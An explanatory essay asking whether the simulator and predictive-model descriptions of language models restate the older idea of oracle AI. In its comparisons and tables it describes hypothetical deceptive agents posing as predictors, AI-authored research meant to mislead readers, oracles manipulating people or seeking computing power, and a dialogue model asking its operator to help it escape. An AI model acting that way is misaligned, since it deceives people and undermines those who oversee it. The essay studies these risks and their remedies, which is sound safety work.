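# Are simulators and predictive models a revival of oracle AI?

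## Oracle AI, language models and the two newer descriptions

An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions. Researchers who worried about very capable machines were interested in it as a compromise. People would get the knowledge of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, without giving it robots, money or a network connection. The idea stayed hypothetical for years because no machine could answer open questions in ordinary language. Large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text, now can, and typing a question into one and reading the reply is much like consulting an oracle.

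In 2022 and 2023, safety researchers proposed describing language models as simulators or as predictive models. In the second description, people steer the model by conditioning, which means they supply an observation and get the model's prediction of what would accompany or follow it. Both descriptions are of a system that takes text in and gives text out, as oracle AI did, so they may differ from it only in vocabulary. If so, the objections to oracles in the older literature apply to them too.

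### The oracle proposal

The wiki of the online forum LessWrong credits the name "Oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Thinking inside the box*, defining an Oracle AI as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". They saw no strong reason to think machines could not surpass human intelligence. A superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, which might be flawed, and getting goals right in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle avoids some of these problems by limiting what the system can do.

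The definition restricts what the system can do but not how it works inside. Bostrom left two possibilities open in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 15*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes them, an oracle could be a rational agent that can act only through its answers, or it could have no agent-like character at all. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because a confined agent may have goals and try to achieve them through its answers. A system with no goals poses less of that risk, though its answers may still do harm.

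According to LessWrong's summary, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered several methods of controlling an oracle, including "boxing" (physical security around the machine), restricting questions to those that are safe to ask, and utility indifference, which means shaping the system's preferences so that it gains nothing by bringing about one outcome rather than another. They also looked at ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy. But an answer must be informative as well as accurate. If someone asks when the last ferry leaves, the reply "after the one before it" is true but doesn't tell them the time.

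The 2012 assessment was that oracle AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Even a perfectly contained oracle can affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from this problem.

A more basic objection was that an oracle without goals may be impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued that a system has to pick a few correct beliefs out of a vast number of wrong ones, and that any process able to do this is already optimising for something. Such a process could then find that more computing power would improve its answers, which would give it a reason to acquire more. The reading group's next post, *Superintelligence 16*, contains a reply of sorts. It says that a machine may select its outputs for their accuracy as descriptions and not for their effect on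 the world, in which case selection alone does not make it dangerous. Neither side could point to a working system. The disagreement is over whether "optimises for accuracy" describes a goal that the system would act on the world to achieve or only a standard that its outputs meet, and that depends on how the system is built.

### Genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom placed the oracle among several types, or "castes", of advanced AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour.

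*Superintelligence 15* reports Bostrom's view that each caste could more or less emulate the others, because people can ask an oracle for the blueprint of an agent and build it, or order a genie to do nothing but answer questions. So the castes differ mainly as approaches to control, and little in what they could ultimately accomplish. The same post suggests sorting them by how far the system acts on its own preferences and how much say humans continue to have in what it does. Oracles are hard to place even then, since an oracle may be a kind of tool or a tightly constrained genie.

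The concept closest to an oracle is a tool, and people have argued over the boundary between them since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered Google Maps as the model of a safe AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. In Karnofsky's scheme, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries out the action. He thought a tool, which has no wishes, was quite different from the oracles he had seen others discuss, which were either hostile intelligences trapped in a box or intelligences with motives carefully built to make them want to help. Much of what people later said about language models follows the same reasoning. Whether that reasoning separates language models from oracles depends on which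 of Bostrom's two kinds of oracle one means, the confined agent or the system with no agent inside.

### How a language model produces text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build language models. They collect and clean a large amount of text, pre-train a model on it, and then fine-tune the model. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It repeats this exercise an enormous number of times.

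Suppose a document contains the sentence "The last ferry leaves at nine." The model receives the first five words and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.5 for "nine", 0.2 for "eight", 0.1 for "midnight", with the remaining 0.2 spread over everything else. The penalty, or loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

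Here the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the document had continued with "midnight", the loss would have been −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process on more text. If half of the passages that begin this way continue with "nine", a model achieves the lowest average loss by giving "nine" a probability of exactly one half. The real ferry affects the loss only through what people have written about it, so a misprinted timetable counts as much as a correct one.

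A model that has had only this training is called a base model. A program generates text from it by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the passage, and running the model again on the longer passage. The text a person supplies at the start is called the prompt, and it strongly affects what follows. If the prompt is a passenger's question to a ticket clerk about the last ferry, the likely continuation is the clerk's reply, with a time in it. If the prompt is the opening of a novel about a shipwreck, the same model, unchanged, will probably continue the story with a captain, a storm and the decisions that lead to the wreck.

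Most people never use a base model, because developers post-train it to behave as an assistant or an agent, using examples of good replies or reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as drawing out and refining one persona, a stable character called the Assistant, from the many characters that the model learned to simulate in pre-training.

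### The simulator and the predictive model

The idea of simulated characters goes back to September 2022, when a writer who publishes as janus proposed the name "simulator" for models that learn by predicting their data. The proposal distinguishes simulators from simulacra, which discussions of AI tend to conflate. The simulator is the trained model, which works as a rule for getting from one moment of a text to the next. A simulacrum is anything the rule generates, such as a ticket clerk, a captain or a storm. janus compares the pair to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. Physics governs people who have plans, but physics itself has none. Similarly, a simulated captain may plan to save his ship while the model that generates him has no stake in whether it sinks, and one model may run several characters at once whose aims conflict. On this view the model is not an oracle, because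 its training rewards it for being realistic rather than right. The idea remains in use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites janus among the sources of the still unconfirmed hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate the personas in their data.

A few months later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., January 2023) gave a description that shifts the focus from the characters to the world around them. It treats the process that collects training text as a kind of camera, pointed at the world through the internet. To predict what the camera will show, a model needs some picture of the world that produces the text. For example, a model given a harbour notice cancelling tonight's ferry can predict better by inferring a storm or a strike, because either would affect what people write next. A prompt is then an observation from which the model infers what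 sort of world would have produced it, although the observation may be misleading about the facts. Hubinger and colleagues do not claim to know that language models work this way. They list other possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They assume the predictive description for the sake of inquiry and ask what people could safely do with such a model. Their ambitious leading example is to have it predict the output of a long research project that never took place.

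The two descriptions are closely related, and Hubinger and colleagues build openly on janus. The simulator description emphasizes a process that runs forward and the characters who act in it, while the predictive model description emphasizes inference about a hidden world and includes a proposal for how to use such models.

### What would count as a restatement

Oracle AI was a design for a machine that did not exist, whereas the simulator describes machines that did, so the description can be false in a way that a design cannot. This makes it hard to judge whether the newer descriptions merely restate the older idea, and none of these works provides a test. The four comparisons that follow were devised for this report, and someone else might reasonably choose others. They cover the kind of system, its use, its hazards and the remedies.

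Comparing kinds of system involves looking at what training rewards and whether anything inside the system has aims. The result depends heavily on how "oracle" is defined. A language model behind a plain text window is already close to being an oracle if the term covers anything that affects the world only through its answers. The match is much less clear if an oracle must also have been built to answer truthfully.

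Use covers what people want from the system and how they get it. In the classical picture of an oracle, a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. Someone who has a model continue a story for a hundred pages, or predict a research paper from a world that differs from ours, may be asking a question indirectly or doing something else. A match in use proves little on its own, because Bostrom's castes can imitate one another.

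The comparison of hazards covers three from the debate over oracles. A prediction may help bring about what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse leads depositors to withdraw their money. A system that predicts the world may have to predict what other AI systems, including dangerous ones, will write. The text a system produces may manipulate its reader. If a hazard carries over unchanged, that supports the view that the newer descriptions restate the idea of oracle AI. If it carries over but arises differently, for example from a simulated character rather than the system's own aims, the case is mixed.

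Remedies are perhaps the most telling of the four, because a remedy works only if it rests on a roughly correct account of the danger. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposes two designs. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, which removes the incentive to influence readers. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. Both designs assume that the system might otherwise use its answers to get something. Hubinger and colleagues rely mainly on choosing the right observations to condition on, so that the model predicts people we would want to hear from. If the two oracle designs would make a predictor safe as well, the case for calling it an oracle is strong. But if careful conditioning prevents harms that those designs cannot, the newer description has added something, even if the system still only answers questions.

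## The view that simulators and predictors are oracle AI renamed

In 2022, people used GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI, by sending it text through a programming interface and getting a continuation back. The model did nothing between requests, usually kept no memory of earlier ones, and could produce only text. janus argues that such models are not oracles, but concedes that this arrangement perfectly matches Bostrom's picture of an oracle if we ignore what the text says. janus also grants that people can get a model to act as an oracle. If the prompt lists questions with correct answers and ends with a new question, the most likely continuation is another correct answer.

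janus puts the resemblance down to how people chose to use the models. But the definition that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2012 was also about use. By that definition a language model behind a plain text window was an oracle in 2022, whatever went on inside it, and the newer descriptions are accounts of how one particular oracle works.

People also hoped that predictive models would offer the same compromise that made oracles attractive in 2012. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (January 2023), say that an oracle might be powerful enough for a "pivotal act", a step that greatly reduces the danger from AI, and might be easier to align with human interests than other systems because its domain is narrower. Hubinger and colleagues want a predictive model for the same purpose, and their example of a pivotal act is a large advance in safety research. They expect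 prediction to be the easiest objective to instil in a model because it is so simple.

### Who has said so

Few people have defended at length the view that simulators and predictors are oracle AI renamed. Rubi and Johannes state it most plainly near the start of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, where they write that simulators and generative models "can be thought of as types of oracles". They don't argue for this, presumably because it follows directly from the usual definition of an oracle.

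Later in the post, though, they do make use of it, suggesting generative models as a way to train a counterfactual oracle. They use that term more broadly than *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* did, for any oracle that predicts a world in which its own answer has no influence. Given text about a world that differs from ours, a next-token predictor that generalises as hoped may predict what would happen there. This is conditioning, and someone who first met the idea in this post would think of it as a way of running an oracle.

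*What are the risks of an oracle AI*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a more casual example. It supposes that developers scale up a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the same family as GPT-3) until it has general intelligence, and calls the result an "oracle" because people query it and it outputs a prediction. It then asks how a system trained only to output the most likely next input could "go rogue". The post shows how people use the word "oracle" more than it argues that this usage is right.

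Others have considered Bostrom's categories and concluded that language models don't fit them. Zack M. Davis, commenting on janus's essay, argues that language models are none of the four types in Bostrom's book, and that the assistant people talk to is a simulated character, not the AI itself. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* criticises janus's account but agrees that the oracle, genie, tool and agent categories do not properly contain models that learn by predicting their data, so the point probably doesn't depend on accepting janus's vocabulary.

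Anyone who wants a fuller case for the restatement view therefore has to reconstruct it from what the newer writers cited and the dangers they described.

### What the newer writers took from the oracle literature

The closest link between oracle AI and predictive models is the people who worked on both. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* credits Rubi and Johannes, who worked on it in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, with Evan Hubinger as a mentor. The bibliography of Hubinger and colleagues gives their full names, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, and adds Adam Jermyn as a third author. All three also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Hubinger and Kate Woolverton. The post announces forthcoming work with Hubinger and Woolverton on using generative models in this way, so in January 2023 much the same group was writing about both oracles and predictive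 models.

By that time the oracle had also become more like a language model. The 2012 proposal had not specified a training method. Hubinger and colleagues cite *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, and a 2019 post by Wei Dai whose title equates counterfactual oracles with a form of supervised learning, which is training on examples with known answers. Rubi and Johannes explain that, on a small, random share of occasions, the operators hide the oracle's prediction until the outcome is known, and they update the model only on those occasions. An oracle trained this way learns from recorded outcomes, much as a base model learns from recorded text.

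Rubi and Johannes point out that this procedure could give different results from training on historical data. In ordinary operation, people would read and react to most of the oracle's answers, whereas nobody who wrote the historical data was reacting to the model. But most of their post is about an oracle trained on a historical data set, and a base model fits that description well.

The bibliography omits *Thinking inside the box* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the two works that did most to set out the idea of an oracle. It also omits *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine, although Hubinger and colleagues thank Demski for conversations. They draw on the later, more technical writing about the incentives of a system scored on its predictions, rather than the earlier work on boxes and permitted questions. They may have taken that earlier work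 for granted, or thought it had little bearing on language models.

When Hubinger and colleagues define a predictive model, they start from a comparison with a camera, which comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report concerns a machine that predicts what security cameras will show. If a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera, the machine may correctly predict a picture of a diamond that is no longer there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a way to extract the machine's information about the diamond itself. Hubinger and colleagues ask what people could safely do with the predicted pictures alone. A supporter of the restatement view can reply that the camera predictor is also an oracle under another name, since it too only reports. Even so, the predictive model draws on at least two earlier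 ideas, and the one Hubinger and colleagues start from was not called an oracle.

The evidence that the simulator idea descends from oracle AI is weaker. janus knew the older idea well and thanked Hubinger and Treutlein for comments on a draft. But janus discusses Bostrom's oracle in the essay as one of several categories that are unsuitable for GPT, which is, if anything, evidence against descent.

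### The old objections and their newer forms

Most of the worries that people had about oracles have a counterpart in the work on predictive models.

| Objection | In the debate over oracles | In the work on predictive models |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction helps to bring about what it predicts | Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose an oracle that earns its score only when nobody has read the answer | Hubinger and colleagues (January 2023) list self-fulfilling prophecies among the potentially fatal problems |
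| The system predicts another AI | Rubi and Johannes (January 2023): an oracle asked about a world without it predicts the answer of its replacement | Hubinger and colleagues (January 2023): a request for exceptional research may lead the model to predict a dangerous AI as its author |
| The text manipulates its reader | Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017): an oracle with goals may use its answers to gain influence | Hubinger and colleagues (January 2023): the predicted AI may write research meant to mislead whoever reads the prediction |
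| The system turns out to have aims of its own | Yudkowsky, reported in *Superintelligence 16* (2014): a process that selects accurate beliefs may seek more computing power | Hubinger and colleagues (January 2023): training may produce a deceptive agent that poses as a predictor |
| The output is accurate but useless | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) look for ways to measure accuracy, but an accurate answer can still be uninformative | Hubinger and colleagues (January 2023): the model may predict a parody of the research, or a longer version of the prompt |

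Some of these pairs are better evidence than others. The two statements about predicting another AI date from the same month and share some authors, so they can't show that an old objection survived into a new literature. They look more like one group working on a single problem under two names, which supports the restatement view in a different way. For manipulation and hidden aims, the gap in time is longer, and the newer writers describe the source of the danger differently. An oracle with goals manipulates people for its own ends, while in the newer account of manipulation the predictor may have no goals, and the danger comes from an author whose words it is predicting.

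The two January texts also discuss very similar remedies. Rubi and Johannes consider asking an oracle about a world in which it does not exist, so that its answer can't affect what it predicts. But people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get one. Rubi and Johannes therefore consider a world in which nobody can build oracles. They say such a world might still produce useful safety research, but would not help in working out policies to delay advanced AI.

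Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning on events that would hold back AI development, such as a natural disaster that destroys computer chip factories, and then reading the safety research people write afterward. This is nearly the same as training an oracle to predict a world where oracles are impossible. Rubi and Johannes had said that nobody knew how to do that, because operators can't arrange for some of their questions to resolve in such a world. With a model that accepts any passage of text as an observation, people at least have something to try.

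### Whether shared dangers make a shared kind

Many things other than oracle AIs can produce self-fulfilling predictions. People do so without any machine in asset bubbles. Rubi and Johannes illustrate the danger with a trusted oracle whose forecast of rising share prices leads people to buy, which makes prices rise. But they also mention prediction markets, where people bet on future events, including two markets on whether a particular person would find a research or romantic partner. A high price makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so the betting may influence the result.

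Other dangers in the table are just as widespread. An AI agent with internet access can manipulate people through what it writes, and the worry that a system will seek more computing power was originally about agents. Finding the same dangers in two systems may therefore show only that people act on what both produce.

Rubi and Johannes also admit that "oracle" is hard to define cleanly, because many existing systems make predictions and their abilities lie on a spectrum. If every system that makes predictions for people is an oracle, then language models certainly qualify, but so do weather models, and the label is not very informative. One commenter on their post uses a narrower definition, in which an oracle takes a plan and predicts how it would turn out, or extrapolates from the present state of the world. The commenter contrasts this with a model that imitates people. A base model that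 continues a sea story would not be an oracle in this sense, although the same model might act as one when given a well-chosen prompt.

Even on the broad definition, "types of oracles" is a weaker claim than "oracles renamed", because a new type can have properties that the rest of its class lacks. The sentence by Rubi and Johannes supports the claim that language models belong in the old category, but they could still be different enough to need their own description.

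Comparing what each group has to assume is a better test than counting the dangers they have in common. Hubinger and colleagues assume that their model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. They therefore expect that a pure predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy, unless it is predicting an agent that would. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle very likely needs to be myopic too if it is to be safe. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces myopia, but say that nobody can yet guarantee this or test for it. A myopic model could still do harm within a single answer by making a self-fulfilling prediction.

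This is better evidence of continuity than the table, because both groups depend on the same unproven property for the same reason. That property does not extend easily to an agent meant to pursue long-term goals, since an agent that ignored everything beyond its next output would be of little use.

Some of the newer problems, however, have no obvious place in the oracle debate. Hubinger and colleagues describe a company that makes decisions by having a model simulate interviews with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers seem to be running a company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and start behaving unpredictably. They count this among the minor challenges and suggest simulating situations that would not make the person suspicious. Someone could also ask a classical oracle what Gates would say, but the worries about oracles were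 about the machine's own goals, whereas this problem comes from a character the machine simulates.

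## The view that a simulator is a different kind of system

The simulated Gates can grow suspicious even though the model that generates him has no suspicions of its own. janus uses this difference between a model and its characters as part of an argument that language models are not oracles. The argument starts from how developers train the models and covers only base models. janus published it shortly before ChatGPT appeared and made post-trained assistants the kind of language model most people know.

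### Realistic text and correct answers

janus traces the habit of treating a language model as an oracle to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on questions paired with correct answers. Engineers had long tested language models on sets of such pairs, and they tested GPT-3 in the same way. People who work like this tend to assume that training rewards the model for being right, and that a task is over once the model has answered. According to janus, Bostrom's idea of an oracle rests on essentially the same assumptions.

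A base model's training rewards realism instead, and the loss shows the difference. Imagine an internet forum where people often ask for the capital of Australia. Three quarters of the replies say Canberra, which is correct, and a quarter say Sydney. (These figures are invented, and they ignore every other reply.) A model that matches the proportions has an average loss of

0.75 × (−ln 0.75) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56

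A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 does worse:

0.75 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 1.16

Training on this forum would therefore push a truthful model towards saying Sydney a quarter of the time, an answer that counts as a mistake for an oracle but can be a success for a base model. If the developers scored both models against an atlas instead, the truthful model would have a loss of about 0.01 and the one that matches the forum about 0.29, so training would push towards the truthful model's answers.

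janus does not regard this as a fault, because a model that always had to say true things would be bad at writing fiction and at imitating celebrities on Twitter. A base model may also not answer at all. On a real forum, the text after a question is sometimes another question, or a complaint about people who don't use search engines.

How well such a model works as an oracle depends heavily on the prompt. janus quotes a user who told a model to simulate a very intelligent version of itself and got the right answer straight away. In another example, a prompt written as Python code raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400 percent. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do with a better prompt, and janus warns that people who test models as though they were oracles will underestimate them.

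### Answers that become part of the question

A language model's answer can become part of its next question because both are text, whereas a program that labels photographs can't take its label "ferry" as the next photograph. The same word already serves as both answer and question in the language model's training. In "The last ferry leaves at nine", the word "leaves" is the answer when the model has seen "The last ferry", and it is part of the question one step later. The model can repeat this indefinitely, and janus describes running GPT-3 on continuous processes for up to hundreds of pages.

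This affects how people would use a powerful model. Someone who thinks of it as an oracle might ask it to predict an article from two thousand years in the future that explains how to make AI safe. janus thinks this is probably a poor method even if the model understands the request, because a finished article doesn't present ideas in the order people work them out. A model with limited power may do better if the prompt starts a process of inquiry, with room for intermediate steps. If the text gives an answer too early, the rest may only rationalise it.

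This objection to the word "oracle" is weaker than the one about truth. The 2012 definition doesn't limit the length of an answer, and a person could always ask an oracle a series of questions. The objection applies mostly to tests with short questions and short answers. But it does explain why janus wanted a word that suggests something running through time.

### The rule and the characters

janus argues that it is misleading to say GPT-3 got a question wrong, because the wrong answer belongs to one simulacrum and not to the simulator. A different prompt might have produced a simulacrum that answered correctly. janus compares this to a student failing an exam. We attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws of physics, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen, and another student under the same laws may have passed. Questions such as "Is GPT an agent?"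 are ambiguous until the person asking says whether they mean the simulator or a simulacrum.

Earlier writing on AI risk usually treated the trained system and the agent with dangerous goals as the same thing, which tends to be true when developers use reinforcement learning. But a base model isn't permanently tied to any character it simulates, and may stop simulating one as soon as the scene changes.

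janus argues against the view that the model is still an agent, with the single goal of predicting text or playing its roles well. janus would expect such an agent to steer towards text that is easy to predict, improve itself, and resist being switched off, but had seen no sign of this. Training also does not encourage such habits, since the model's outputs have no consequences during training.

The general claim, called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. It builds on Bostrom's original orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If agents can be predicted in principle, then agents with any of these combinations can be predicted too. There is no lower limit on the skill of the simulated agents, because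 a model that gets better at prediction can still predict less capable agents. It can also predict things that have no goals, such as the weather.

According to the thesis, one model can produce an oracle, an agent or neither, because the training objective doesn't favour any of them. Which one it produces depends on the prompt and on what usually follows text of that kind. But the thesis assumes that the model has learned to predict its data. If training gave it some other aim, it might favour certain characters over others, and janus accepts that the thesis could then fail.

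### One question in three documents

Suppose a base model receives three passages, each of which stops just before someone gives the capital of Australia. The first is the answer key to a geography examination, and the second is a thread from the forum described above. The third is a novel in which an impostor, who claims to be a retired Australian diplomat, is dining with a widow he means to rob. She has begun to doubt him, and she asks him casually what the capital of his country is. The model might give these probabilities, which are again invented:

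| Passage | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Examination key | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Forum thread | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Novel | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Given the examination key, the model works as an oracle, at least for questions that answer keys usually get right. If the keys in its training data shared a mistake, it would learn to repeat the mistake. Given the forum thread, it produces something like the reply of a randomly chosen forum user, with no plan behind it.

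The impostor in the novel is an agent, because he has a goal and chooses his words to achieve it. He would like to say Canberra. But the model predicts Sydney, because the scene is clearly about to expose him, and janus observes that an ambitious villain's downfall through overconfidence is a familiar pattern in stories. The same model generates both the impostor's plan and the line that ruins it. It gives Canberra a lower probability than it did when it completed the examination key, but that doesn't mean it has less information about Australia.

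A truthful oracle would say Canberra in all three cases, unless someone asked it what the impostor says. A supporter of the restatement view could use that exception to argue that a base model may be an oracle that always answers the same question, which is what comes next in a document like this one. janus agrees that every prompt is a question in this sense. But such an oracle answers questions about documents, so a person who wants to know about Australia has to find a document in which the likely words are also true. That is less than people hoped for when they proposed oracles as a source of reliable knowledge.

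### Whether "simulator" is the right word

Much of the criticism of janus depends on what "simulate" means. In a modest sense, a program simulates when it samples tokens one after another, with the text so far as the state of a small world and the model as the rule for changing it. In a stronger sense, the network simulates by running an internal copy of whatever produced the text to find each token. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) proposes something close to the stronger sense with its "simulator hypothesis", which holds that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causes behind it. Predicting a conversation may then require simulating the speakers' thoughts.

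Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects the word "simulator". He imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the page gets the product first and would have to factor it, which is far harder. Copying the writer's procedure wouldn't help, because that procedure starts from the primes. Yudkowsky also describes an actress who predicts and performs another person's mistakes, though she need not be prone to them herself. He concludes that predicting people can take more intelligence than being one of them, and that a model trained to do it would probably not think the way people do.

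One reply to Yudkowsky's post accuses him of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim but defending only a modest one. His examples show that the training task is prediction, but he concludes that the trained models are predictors and not simulators. The reply is right about this, since a task doesn't dictate how a network performs it. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that a person predicts the next sensation at the same level where an AI predicts the next token, and that defining either of them that way confuses levels.

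Even so, the list of primes is a serious problem for the stronger sense of "simulate", though not for the modest one, because an exact re-enactment of the writer would not help there. Davis, who defends janus's essay, agrees that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation step by step internally. He suggests that janus might have done better to use another word, and thinks the argument would still hold.

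*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* raises a different difficulty, which is that no single world or speaker corresponds to what the model predicts. Its example is a prompt that reads like the opening of a news story about the American senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, the post estimates that an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 percent to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even if that probability rose to 100 percent, it would still be uncertain which of the newspaper's writers wrote the text, and when.

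The forum thread shows how this uncertainty works. Suppose that careful posters write 60 percent of the replies and say Canberra 95 percent of the time, while careless posters write the rest and say Canberra 45 percent of the time. The model's probability for Canberra is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75

which describes neither kind of poster. If the program happens to draw "Sydney", the probability that the writer is careless rises from 0.40 to (0.4 × 0.55) / 0.25 = 0.88, and the model continues the reply accordingly. The character becomes more definite as the text grows.

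A commenter on the post says they had always understood "simulator" to mean a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the text supplies more information. The post's author agrees that this is the correct reading of janus and objects only that it isn't what people normally mean by a simulation. A co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, also commenting, says that reasons like these led the group to prefer "predictor", and calls the disagreement with janus one of terminology. Another commenter defends "simulator" because it distinguishes the model from its characters, and says that people who speak only of prediction end up asking whether the model is an agent that wants to minimise its loss.

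### Good predictors that write badly

The other problem in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* is harder to fix by choosing another word. janus expects a model's generated text to become harder to distinguish from the training data as the model gets better at its training task. But the post shows that a model can be very good at prediction and still generate text that no one would ever write.

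Take a good language model and add a token that never occurs in its training data. Now alter the model so that it always gives this token a probability of 1 percent, and reduces its other probabilities in proportion. The extra loss on real text is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But when the altered model generates a thousand tokens, the chance that the strange token turns up at least once is

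1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

The model could do anything after that token, because the token never appears in the data and so the loss never measures what follows it.

The behaviour in the post's other example would not raise the model's training loss. Every document in the example begins with the hash of a random passage, followed by the passage itself, so the two always match in real documents. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to work backwards from. A model writing its own document has to produce the hash first, and then cannot find a passage that fits it. The model could check whether the two match and so detect that it was reading its own output. Training would not constrain what it did next, because the training data contains no mismatches.

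A model with the lowest possible loss would avoid both problems, because its output would have exactly the same distribution as the data. The post grants this, but every real model is imperfect. The post also mentions that language models often fall into repetitive loops that are very rare in human writing, although its author is not sure the explanation is the same.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, expects something similar in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. As a model continues its own text, small errors accumulate until the text becomes unlike anything the model was trained on. A future model might also detect that a machine wrote the text and begin to imitate earlier language models. One commenter replies that janus's long sessions involved a lot of human help in choosing among continuations and editing the prompt. If so, the sessions are weaker evidence of what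 a model can sustain alone.

Barnes also questions whether there is always a correct answer for the simulation to approach. Someone might prompt a model with the description of an experiment so expensive that nobody has run it, and ask for the results. The model may predict what a person would have made up if the description had appeared in the training data. Those made-up results need not resemble what the experiment would show, but readers who picture a simulation of the world are likely to expect the real ones.

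A smaller case supports Barnes's preference for thinking about the data. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023), which cites Barnes, gives examples of a language model writing reviews of non-existent films in the names of characters known for their honesty. An honest character should admit to never having heard of the film, but a page headed as a film review nearly always contains a review. One can keep the simulator description by saying that the model simulates the page rather than the character, but then facts about web pages explain the result.

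Barnes corrects the idea that a model's computation serves only the next token. Training adjusts the whole network together, so computation at an early word can help with later predictions. Commenters agree, but they distinguish this from predicting a less likely word now to make a later one easier to predict, which training on fixed text does not encourage. A model may still devote less computation to one prediction to improve others. This narrower kind of myopia still meets Hubinger and colleagues' needs, but it makes the system less simple than janus's comparison with a law of physics suggests.

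### A difference in kind that leaves the dangers in place

janus's claim that simulators are a different kind of system is convincing for base models. None of these critics disputes that training rewards matching the data whether or not the data is true, and most of them accept that a character's goals need not be the model's. A base model can still be called an oracle under the 2012 definition, but the name doesn't imply that its answers are attempts at the truth. One commenter on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* thinks even this difference disappears once developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, and considers ChatGPT a typical oracle with less than superhuman intelligence.

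The difference does not make a base model safe. If a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, some will have harmful goals, and they can be as capable as the model allows. Bereska and Gavves accept that language models are simulators and still list two ways dangerous agents may arise: as characters in the generated text, or through fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They mention a dialogue model at Google that persuaded its operator it was sentient and asked for help to get out. It made little difference to the operator whether the words came from a character or from the model.

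The separation between a simulator and its simulacra may not last either. Barnes suggests that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could predict some text better by assuming that its author is a language model trying to predict as accurately as possible. If this assumption helped often enough, training might build the imagined author into how the model works in general. The simulator would then have the aims of one of its simulacra. Barnes calls this speculative and doesn't claim that it has happened.

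In one respect, a base model may be harder to trust than the oracle it resembles. An oracle's operators can score the answers it gives, but a base model's developers score its predictions of text that other people wrote and then use it to generate new text. A low loss on those predictions guarantees much less about the text it generates.

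## The view that a conditioned predictor is an oracle with a new means of control

A base model's answer is likely to be true only if the likely words in the document it is continuing are also true. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limitation and use it as the basis of a method. They leave the model unchanged and choose the observation it is conditioned on, so that the text most likely to go with that observation is worth reading. Anyone who still wants to call the model an oracle could say that this method is a new way of controlling it.

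### From the camera to the prediction

The camera in this proposal is the whole process that produces training text. Something happens in the world, somebody writes about it on a website, and software copies the page. Filters discard some pages, and another program cuts the rest into tokens. To predict the result well, a model has to represent the camera as well as the world. If the filters discarded every page in Welsh, for example, the best prediction would give Welsh pages no probability, however many existed.

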